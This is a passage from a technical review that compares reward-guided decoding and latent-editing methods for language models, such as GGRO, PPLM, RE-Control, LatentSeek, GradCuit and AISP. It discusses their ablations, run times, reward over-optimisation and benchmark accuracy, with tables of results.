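| Full GGRO | 26.0 | 95.0 | 54.0 |
| No gradient | 38.0 | 93.0 | 52.9 |
| Nudging token sampled | 29.7 | 89.0 | 53.3 |
| Trigger based on top probability | 32.0 | 91.0 | 52.4 |

Without the gradient, GGRO becomes best-of-N applied to one segment at a time. Removing it raised the share of harmful answers by 12 points but lowered accuracy by only two questions on ARC-Challenge and about two questions on MMLU-Pro.

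The gradient-free version also differs from GGRO in that it samples its segments from the base model, while GGRO continues its segments with the most probable token at each step. Sampling causes more errors in a chain of reasoning, so it might explain some or all of the small losses in accuracy. This difference also weakens the evidence about the sign, since GGRO's segments might have earned higher rewards because they contained fewer errors.

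Sampling the nudging token from the gradient-based distribution, as DAB does, often produced incoherent or improbable tokens. On ARC-Challenge, it did worse than using no gradient. Lin and Zhang say that the gradients of large reward models are noisy, and that taking the top-ranked token makes decoding more stable. That token can still be wrong, but sampling can also pick tokens ranked far lower.

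The third change triggers a nudge when the top token's probability is low. This version did worse on all three tests, which suggests that entropy is the better trigger. But Lin and Zhang do not give the probability threshold, so it may have done worse only because it intervened too often or too rarely.

They also varied the entropy threshold on 100 requests from HEx-PHI.

| Threshold | Nudging tokens, % of response | Harmful answers, % |
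|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 16.2 | 25 |
| 1.0 | 13.8 | 25 |
| 1.5 | 9.7 | 26 |
| 1.75 | 8.5 | 30 |
| 2.0 | 6.3 | 38 |
| 2.5 | 3.1 | 38 |

With a threshold below 1.5, the additional nudges had almost no effect, so the useful changes on these requests came where the base model was very uncertain. With a threshold above 1.5, GGRO missed some of those positions. Differences of a few points in these results may be due to chance. In a separate comparison on the same 100 requests, apparently with the same settings, 22% of GGRO's answers were harmful.

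### Run time and over-optimisation

GGRO saves the most time on long answers. For 100 questions, it took 367 minutes on MMLU-Pro and 274 on ARC-Challenge, while best-of-64 took 1,293 and 1,092. On HH-RLHF, where answers are short and the lower threshold triggers more nudges, GGRO took 252 minutes and best-of-64 took 201. GGRO used less memory than best-of-64 because it works on one response at a time.

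Best-of-64 may not be the strongest competitor, though. When Lin and Zhang increased the number of samples from 2 to 48 on MMLU-Pro, best-of-N's accuracy rose and then fell while its reward kept rising. This is over-optimisation, so using fewer samples would have been more accurate and taken less compute. GGRO's accuracy rose steadily as the number of versions per segment went from one to eight.

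Lin and Zhang attribute GGRO's resistance to its small number of candidates, which keeps it away from extreme scores. But GGRO makes a new selection for every segment, so even a few candidates per segment can add up to a lot of optimisation. Taking the best of eight samples can move a distribution by 1.2 nats. Over 20 segments, the gradient-free version of GGRO could move it by 24 nats, while best-of-48 on complete responses can move it by only 2.9.

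A simpler explanation is that GGRO did not push the reward as high as best-of-N did. Its reward rose moderately and then levelled off, so it may never have reached the scores at which best-of-N started to fail. Comparing the accuracy of the two methods at equal reward would show whether GGRO's high-scoring answers are more trustworthy.

### How much the gradient adds to selection

For both methods, we can split the total improvement into what selection achieves without a gradient and what the full method adds. The selection column shows results from best-of-8 for ∇-Reasoner and from the gradient-free version of GGRO.

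| Method and test | Unmodified | Selection only | Full method | Share added by the full method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ∇-Reasoner, MATH-500, Qwen base | 43.8 | 70.2 | 71.0 | 3% |
| ∇-Reasoner, MATH-500, Qwen Instruct | 71.2 | 77.8 | 80.4 | 28% |
| ∇-Reasoner, MATH-500, Llama Instruct | 40.6 | 52.2 | 55.8 | 24% |
| GGRO, ARC-Challenge, 8B | 84.0 | 93.0 | 95.0 | 18% |
| GGRO, MMLU-Pro, 8B | 44.1 | 52.9 | 54.0 | 11% |
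| GGRO, HEx-PHI, 8B (lower is better) | 54.0 | 38.0 | 26.0 | 43% |

Selection accounts for most of the improvement in every row. The last column only roughly measures the gradient's contribution, because the full methods have other advantages. ∇-Reasoner reuses the beginnings of good responses, and GGRO avoids random sampling within segments. These advantages could account for all of the small differences in accuracy on the reasoning tests. Wang and colleagues claim an improvement of more than 20% over a single greedy answer, but best-of-8 achieves nearly all of that improvement with the Qwen base model.

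The HEx-PHI result is the best evidence that the gradient itself helps. The 12-point difference is too large to dismiss as noise. A plausible explanation is that one well-placed word that sampling seldom finds can turn a harmful answer into a refusal, whereas fixing a mathematical error often requires several coordinated changes.

A better control would change only the source of the new token in each algorithm. For ∇-Reasoner, that means sampling the token from the original logits at the same positions. For GGRO, it means starting each new version of a segment with the base model's next most probable token and continuing greedily. Neither paper reports this experiment, although it would need less compute than the full methods because it has no backward passes.

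## Optimising hidden states instead of logits

SEA and ∇-Reasoner change the base model's logits directly. The model computes those logits from a hidden state, or latent, so a search can change the hidden state instead. This leaves far fewer numbers to optimise, but it does not prevent drift.

### What a latent can and cannot reach

At each position, the last layer of the network produces a vector h, and a matrix W turns it into logits:

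z = Wh

W has one row wₖ for each token, so token k's logit is wₖ·h. In *Pref-CTRL* (2026), which edits last-layer latents, h has 4,096 entries. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, such a model's logit vectors lie in a subspace of at most 4,096 dimensions. A 100-token response would have ten million logits but only about 410,000 latent entries.

Optimising hidden states therefore cannot produce every distribution. Suppose that h is a single number and that tokens A, B and C have rows 2, 1 and 0. Their logits are 2h, h and 0, so B's logit always lies between the other two and its probability never exceeds one third. Optimising the logits directly could raise B's probability to nearly 1.

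Latents also tie tokens together. If g is the gradient with respect to the logits, the gradient with respect to h is Wᵀg, and a step of size η changes logit i by

η Σₖ (wᵢ·wₖ) gₖ

The factor pᵢ that slows improbable tokens in logit ascent has much less effect here, because a rare token's logit rises about as fast as a common token's if their rows are similar. The search can therefore promote a rare synonym of a good word, but just as easily a rare word that doesn't fit.

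Every latent decodes to some distribution, because the softmax accepts any logits, but the model wouldn't necessarily produce that latent at that point in the text. For example, a latent from a context where the model was about to write "dogs" and one from a context where it was about to write "runs" are both normal, but side by side they decode to "dogs runs". One could assemble almost any string of words this way, including gibberish. Fluency therefore requires each latent to fit the text before it as well as stay within its normal range.

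### Backpropagation and the policy gradient

Papers on latents use the word "gradient" for two different calculations. Backpropagation differentiates the reward model itself:

∇ₕr ≈ Wᵀ ∂r/∂z

Here ∂r/∂z comes from soft tokens or the straight-through estimator, so the reward has to be differentiable and the two models need compatible vocabularies.

The policy gradient applies the score-function estimator to a latent, using a whole sampled response y:

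∇ₕE[r(y)] = E[r(y) ∇ₕ log π(y | h)]

For a single token, ∇ₕ log π(y | h) is w_y − Σ pₖwₖ. The method uses the reward only as a number, so it can come from a pass/fail checker or a neural network. But the reward for one response doesn't show which other tokens would have been better.

Suppose tokens A, B and C have probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and a checker gives 0 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one. If the model samples A and the answer is wrong, the gradient for the logits is (−0.3, 0.2, 0.1). B's logit rises twice as much as C's, regardless of which is correct, because B is twice as likely under the base model. If the answer is correct, the gradient is zero.

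### Plug and Play Language Models

The method that Dathathri and colleagues published in 2019, PPLM, changes latents throughout the network. At every layer, a transformer stores two vectors for each earlier token, a key and a value, and uses them to compute the tokens that follow. Before each new token, PPLM shifts these stored vectors in the direction of

∇ log p(a | H + ΔH)

where H stands for the keys and values, ΔH for the shift so far and a for the desired attribute, such as a positive tone. After three to ten steps, GPT-2 computes the next token's distribution from the shifted vectors. For the sentiment classifier, PPLM gets its gradient by backpropagation through a soft token. Dathathri and colleagues decided against the policy gradient and the Gumbel-softmax because both would slow convergence.

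To limit drift, they add two safeguards. One is a penalty on the KL divergence between the shifted and original next-token distributions, with a weight of 0.01. The other, called fusion, samples the token from a mixture proportional to

p_shifted^γ × p_original^(1−γ)

with γ between 0.8 and 0.95. With γ = 0.9, a token whose probability has risen from 0.0001 to 0.5 still gets a weight of 0.21, so fusion is a gentle brake.

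Human judges checked whether the text had the requested topic or sentiment and rated its fluency from 1 to 5.

| Version | On topic, % | Fluency | Right sentiment, % | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified GPT-2 | 11.1 | 3.60 | 19.3 | 3.54 |
| Best of several samples | 15.8 | 3.68 | 41.5 | 3.65 |
| Shifted latents | 46.9 | 3.39 | 39.6 | 2.79 |
| Both | 51.7 | 3.52 | 73.7 | 3.29 |

For topics, shifting the latents helped far more than selection did. For sentiment, the two helped about equally, and combining them worked much better than using either alone. But the sentiment shift lowered the judges' fluency ratings by 0.75 points. Perplexity under a separate language model stayed at about 42, so it didn't reflect the loss of quality that the judges noticed.

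### RE-Control and its value function

In *Aligning Large Language Models with Representation Editing*, Kong, Wang and colleagues (2024) replace the attribute classifier with a value function V, a small network that predicts the reward of the finished text from the last-layer latent at any point in a response. They train V on responses sampled from the base model and scored by a reward model. At the last token, the training target is the actual reward. At earlier tokens, it is V's own prediction one token later.

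During decoding, their method, RE-Control, starts from u = 0 and repeats

u ← u + α∇V(h + u)

It then chooses the next token using the logits W(h + u). Since V takes the hidden state as input, the method needs neither a straight-through estimator nor a shared vocabulary. V is also trained to score unfinished responses, which ordinary reward models do badly.

However, as with reward models, accurate predictions do not guarantee a useful gradient. A latent may predict a high reward because the text so far is polite, but moving h in that direction affects only the choice of the next token, not the earlier text.

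On HH-RLHF with the base model Vicuna-7B, GPT-4 rated RE-Control's answer above the dataset's preferred answer for 75.6% of 300 prompts, compared with 57.6% for the unmodified model and 72.3% for ARGS. A static version that adds the same vector at every position reached 64.3%, so adapting the change to each hidden state seems to matter. RE-Control took 0.85 hours in batches of 32, whereas ARGS, which did not support batching, took 47 hours. When RE-Control also ran without batching, its win rate was 75% at around 155 minutes of computing time, compared with 62% for ARGS.

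GPT-4's judgments did not always match the reward model's scores. With Falcon-7B, RE-Control raised the GPT-4 win rate from 42.3% to 58.0% but the average reward only from 3.44 to 3.51. A competing method that scores partial responses raised the average reward to 4.40 but won only 49.6% of comparisons.

### Latents outside the usual region

RE-Control has no likelihood term. Kong and colleagues keep u small by taking only a few small steps, and they tested what happens with larger steps or more of them. As they increased the step size, the reward rose and then fell. As they increased the number of steps, it rose, fell and rose again. Coherence and diversity dropped to nearly zero. Their diversity score measures how rarely phrases repeat, so the text must have become almost pure repetition. The falls in reward point to errors in V, because the search was increasing V while the reward model's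 score fell. If the later rise came after the text had become repetitive, the reward model was also scoring repetition too highly.

Small steps help because they keep the latents close to those the model normally produces. Suppose the normal latents lie on a circle of radius 1. A step of length 0.1 along the tangent ends 0.005 outside the circle, and a step of length 1 ends 0.41 outside, so the distance grows roughly with the square of the step length. Reward gradients need not point along the tangent, so real steps can move away from the normal latents faster.

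The 2026 evidence comes mainly from activation steering, which adds a chosen direction to the hidden states to make the text, for example, sadder or less toxic. In *A Coin Flip Per Token* (2026), the effect of steering levelled off as its strength increased, while perplexity and repetition got sharply worse beyond the chosen setting. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) compared straight paths between concepts with paths that follow the curved region where hidden states normally lie. The output distributions stayed close to the model's usual ones along the curved paths but moved far from them along the straight paths.

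*Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations* (2026) comes closest to testing whether steering reduces fluency by moving latents out of their usual region. It uses a diffusion model of normal latents to pull steered ones back towards that region. This improved the trade-off between fluency and the strength of the intended concept in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Some of the lost fluency was therefore avoidable, and leaving the region probably caused it. *Why Steering Works* (2026) assumes the same decline in its model, so it adds no independent evidence. Steering vectors are often as long as the latents themselves, while reward-guided changes may be much smaller, so the effect may differ in size for them.

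### LatentSeek

*Seek in the Dark* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) applies the policy gradient to mathematics. Its method, LatentSeek, needs no separate reward model because the base model scores its own answers.

1. The base model writes a solution. The method keeps the last-layer latents of the opening, for example the first 20% of the tokens.
2. The same model gives the solution a score r between −1 and 0. If r is above a threshold, the method stops.
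3. Otherwise, each latent hₜ moves in the direction r ∇ log π(xₜ | hₜ), where xₜ is the token it produced.
4. The latents decode to a new opening, the base model writes the rest as usual, and the method returns to step 2, typically up to ten times.

Because r is never positive, every update makes the current opening less likely. Each latent also changes independently of the others, so the new tokens may not fit together. One opening contained the phrase "down step two andLet", although the final answer was correct. Li and colleagues take such cases to suggest that the best reasoning path for a language model need not resemble human reasoning. A simpler explanation is that the base model solved the problem in the remaining text without using the damaged opening. Replacing the opening with equally garbled text from another problem would help decide between these explanations.

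The table gives the average accuracy of five base models. "Boxed" and "JSON" are formats the prompt can require for the final answer.

| Test and format | Single answer, % | Best-of-N, % | LatentSeek, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, boxed | 73.4 | 80.5 | 83.3 |
| GSM8K, JSON | 61.6 | 62.0 | 77.2 |
| MATH-500, boxed | 60.8 | 61.2 | 64.6 |
| MATH-500, JSON | 45.8 | 47.1 | 51.0 |

Li and colleagues report an average gain of 15.23 points over best-of-N on GSM8K with JSON answers, but the gain is 2.8 points with boxed answers. The smallest model solved 68% of the problems with boxed answers and 15% with JSON, so formatting errors must account for many of its JSON failures. Li and colleagues also rewarded correct formatting in some settings. Much of the JSON gain may therefore come from better formatting rather than better mathematics.

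Two of LatentSeek's controls are meant to show that the reward guides the search. One adds random noise to the latents once, and its accuracy on GSM8K is close to that of a single answer. But this control gets one attempt and no selection, while LatentSeek can try up to ten times and stop when it scores a result highly enough.

In the other, they fixed r at −1, and accuracy on GSM8K with JSON answers fell from 77.2% to 63.0%. A negative reward always pushes away from the current opening, and its size affects only the length of the step. Fixing r therefore leaves the direction of each update unchanged but prevents the method from stopping early. Most of the 14-point drop probably comes from not being able to stop at a good answer.

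Li and colleagues also replaced the self-assigned score with a checker that had the correct answers. Accuracy rose from 80.2% to 90.2% on GSM8K and from 57.8% to 75.5% on MATH-500. With up to 256 updates, a 1.5-billion-parameter model reached 82.8% on MATH-500, above GPT-4o's 74.6%, but GPT-4o had no access to the answers. Any method that produces varied attempts benefits from a checker that stops at the first correct one, and Li and colleagues describe this search as close to blind exploration.

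### GradCuit

Yu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *GradCuit*, object that LatentSeek updates each latent only through the token it decodes to. For latent i, the two methods use

LatentSeek: r ∇ log π(xᵢ | hᵢ)

GradCuit: r Σₜ ∇ log π(xₜ | earlier tokens, all latents)

where each gradient is with respect to that latent. LatentSeek's formula is not a mistake. In LatentSeek, a latent influences the later text only through its own token, so the other terms of the sum are zero. The reward accounts for everything that happens after that token, but it is a single number shared by all the latents. GradCuit changes the architecture so that the other terms exist.

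The method adds a fixed sentence asking for step-by-step reasoning to the prompt and optimises that sentence's latents in the middle of the network. Every token of the answer can attend to these latents through the remaining layers, so every latent receives a gradient from every token. The method never decodes the latents into words, which avoids garbled openings like LatentSeek's. If the base model classifies its own final answer as wrong, the method takes one Adam step and regenerates the whole answer, up to ten times.

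The reward is 0 for an accepted answer and −1 for a rejected one, so each update lowers the probability of the entire rejected answer, including its correct steps. GradCuit's "credit assignment" measures how strongly a latent affects each token, so it cannot identify which token caused the failure. Yu and colleagues found the largest gradients at connecting words such as "because" and "therefore". That might reflect their role in the reasoning, but the gradient of a log-probability also tends to be larger where the model is less certain.

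The table averages accuracy over five base models and both answer formats.

| Method | GPQA-Diamond, % | GSM8K, % | MATH-500, % | Average, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single answer | 30.7 | 82.9 | 60.1 | 57.9 |
| Self-consistency, five samples | 36.0 | 84.8 | 65.5 | 62.1 |
| LatentSeek | 36.0 | 83.7 | 62.7 | 60.8 |
| GradCuit | 38.1 | 86.8 | 68.5 | 64.5 |

GradCuit scored highest in 23 of 30 settings and used an average of 2.4 answers per problem, about half as many as self-consistency. Yu and colleagues ran each setting only once, but an advantage this consistent is unlikely to be due to chance. LatentSeek did worse than self-consistency in these tests, although it had done better in Li and colleagues' own tests.

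For boxed answers, Yu and colleagues also split GradCuit's gain into parts. A single answer was correct 60.5% of the time. Accuracy rose to 62.0% with the fixed sentence added, to 64.2% when the latents were moved in random directions until the model accepted an answer, and to 66.6% with the gradient. At face value, the gradient accounts for 2.4 of the 6.1 percentage points gained.

But the random steps were far shorter than the gradient steps. Yu and colleagues scaled each random step to a total length of 0.001, while Adam's first step moves every entry by about 0.001. For a dozen latents with 4,096 entries each, that gradient step is over 200 times as long. Random steps as long as the gradient steps might do better, by producing more varied answers, or worse, by damaging the latents. Even the tiny random steps gained 2.2 points over the fixed sentence, which suggests that much of the method's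 benefit comes from trying again and checking the result.

### AISP: searching without a reward gradient

*Test-time reward-guided alignment of language models by importance sampling on pre-logit space* (Kanai, Yoshida and colleagues, 2025) presents AISP, a method that searches the last-layer latents using only reward values. AISP keeps an average shift uₜ for each position, initially zero, and repeats three steps.

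1. It draws 32 sets of shifts v from a normal distribution with mean u and variance σ².
2. For each set, the base model writes a response by taking the top token from W(h + v) at every position, and the reward model scores it.
3. The new u is a weighted average of the 32 sets, with weights proportional to exp(r/λ) times a factor that penalises moving far from the base model.

After 32 rounds, AISP returns the best of all 1,024 responses. In a one-dimensional example, shifts of −1, 0.5 and 2 earn rewards of 0, 1 and 2. With λ = 1 and no penalty, the weights are 0.09, 0.24 and 0.67, and the new mean is 1.36. As λ approaches zero, all the weight goes to the best response, and a single round becomes best-of-N.

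AISP never differentiates the reward model, but it does estimate a gradient. For a normal distribution, the derivative of the density with respect to its mean is the density times (v − u)/σ². Leaving out the penalty, it follows that on average

new u − u ≈ σ² ∇ᵤ log E[exp(r/λ)]

The update is a very rough policy gradient for a smoothed reward, because the shifts for 128 tokens have 524,288 entries and 32 random sets of shifts span only 32 directions. The projection of a fixed vector onto those directions typically has less than 1% of the vector's length. In practice, AISP probably works more like a local search, in which each round produces variations on the previous round's best responses.

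Kanai and colleagues compared AISP with two versions of best-of-1,024. One samples tokens in the ordinary way, and the other uses the same random shifts as AISP but never updates their mean. The table shows the rewards from the reward model UltraRM and how often GPT-4 preferred AISP or ordinary best-of-1,024. The remaining comparisons were draws.

| Prompts and base model | Best-of-1,024, sampled | Best-of-1,024, random shifts | AISP | GPT-4 prefers AISP / best-of-1,024, % |
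|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHP, Llama-3-8B | −2.38 | −2.30 | −1.39 | 51.3 / 42.0 |
| SHP, Vicuna-7B | −1.78 | −1.94 | −1.46 | 35.3 / 34.3 |
| SHP, Gemma3-4B | −3.43 | −3.29 | −2.39 | 53.0 / 41.3 |
| HH-RLHF, Llama-3-8B | −2.62 | −2.60 | −2.45 | 41.0 / 41.0 |
| HH-RLHF, Vicuna-7B | −3.08 | −3.02 | −2.86 | 25.0 / 25.0 |
| HH-RLHF, Gemma3-4B | −2.60 | −2.35 | −2.18 | 44.0 / 36.7 |

Six more settings used another reward model. Across all 12, AISP earned a higher reward than ordinary best-of-1,024. GPT-4 preferred AISP in nine settings and best-of-1,024 in one, and was evenly split in the other two. On average, AISP won 42.6% of comparisons and lost 37.6%, so the improvement is real but smaller than the difference in rewards would suggest.

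The version with random shifts differs from AISP only in the update of u, which makes it the kind of control that the LatentSeek and GradCuit experiments lack. Its reward was about the same as that of ordinary sampling, and AISP outperformed it in 11 of 12 settings. Most of AISP's advantage therefore comes from learning between rounds, not from the random shifts.

AISP also stays fairly close to the base model at first. In the early rounds, the shifts changed the top token at only about 10% of positions when the preceding text was held fixed. That share grew later, so the search gradually moved towards less probable responses.

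Its lead over RE-Control is harder to interpret. Kong and colleagues describe RE-Control as generating one response, so comparing it with the best of 1,024 responses is uneven. With Llama-3-8B on SHP, Kanai and colleagues measured a reward of −9.28 for RE-Control. Kong and colleagues used the same reward model but reported −4.39 for RE-Control and −4.64 for the unmodified base model. The two groups must have used different settings or versions of Llama.

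AISP shows that a latent search can beat best-of-N without differentiating the reward model, but it needs many samples and overtook best-of-N only in later rounds. Backpropagation gives a derivative for every latent entry in one pass, but the straight-through estimator introduces errors, which AISP avoids by scoring finished text. None of RE-Control, LatentSeek, GradCuit and AISP backpropagates through a full reward model, so their results don't settle whether backpropagation or AISP's sampling works better for the same computing time. Running both on the same latents, with the same reward model and an independent judge, would answer that question.
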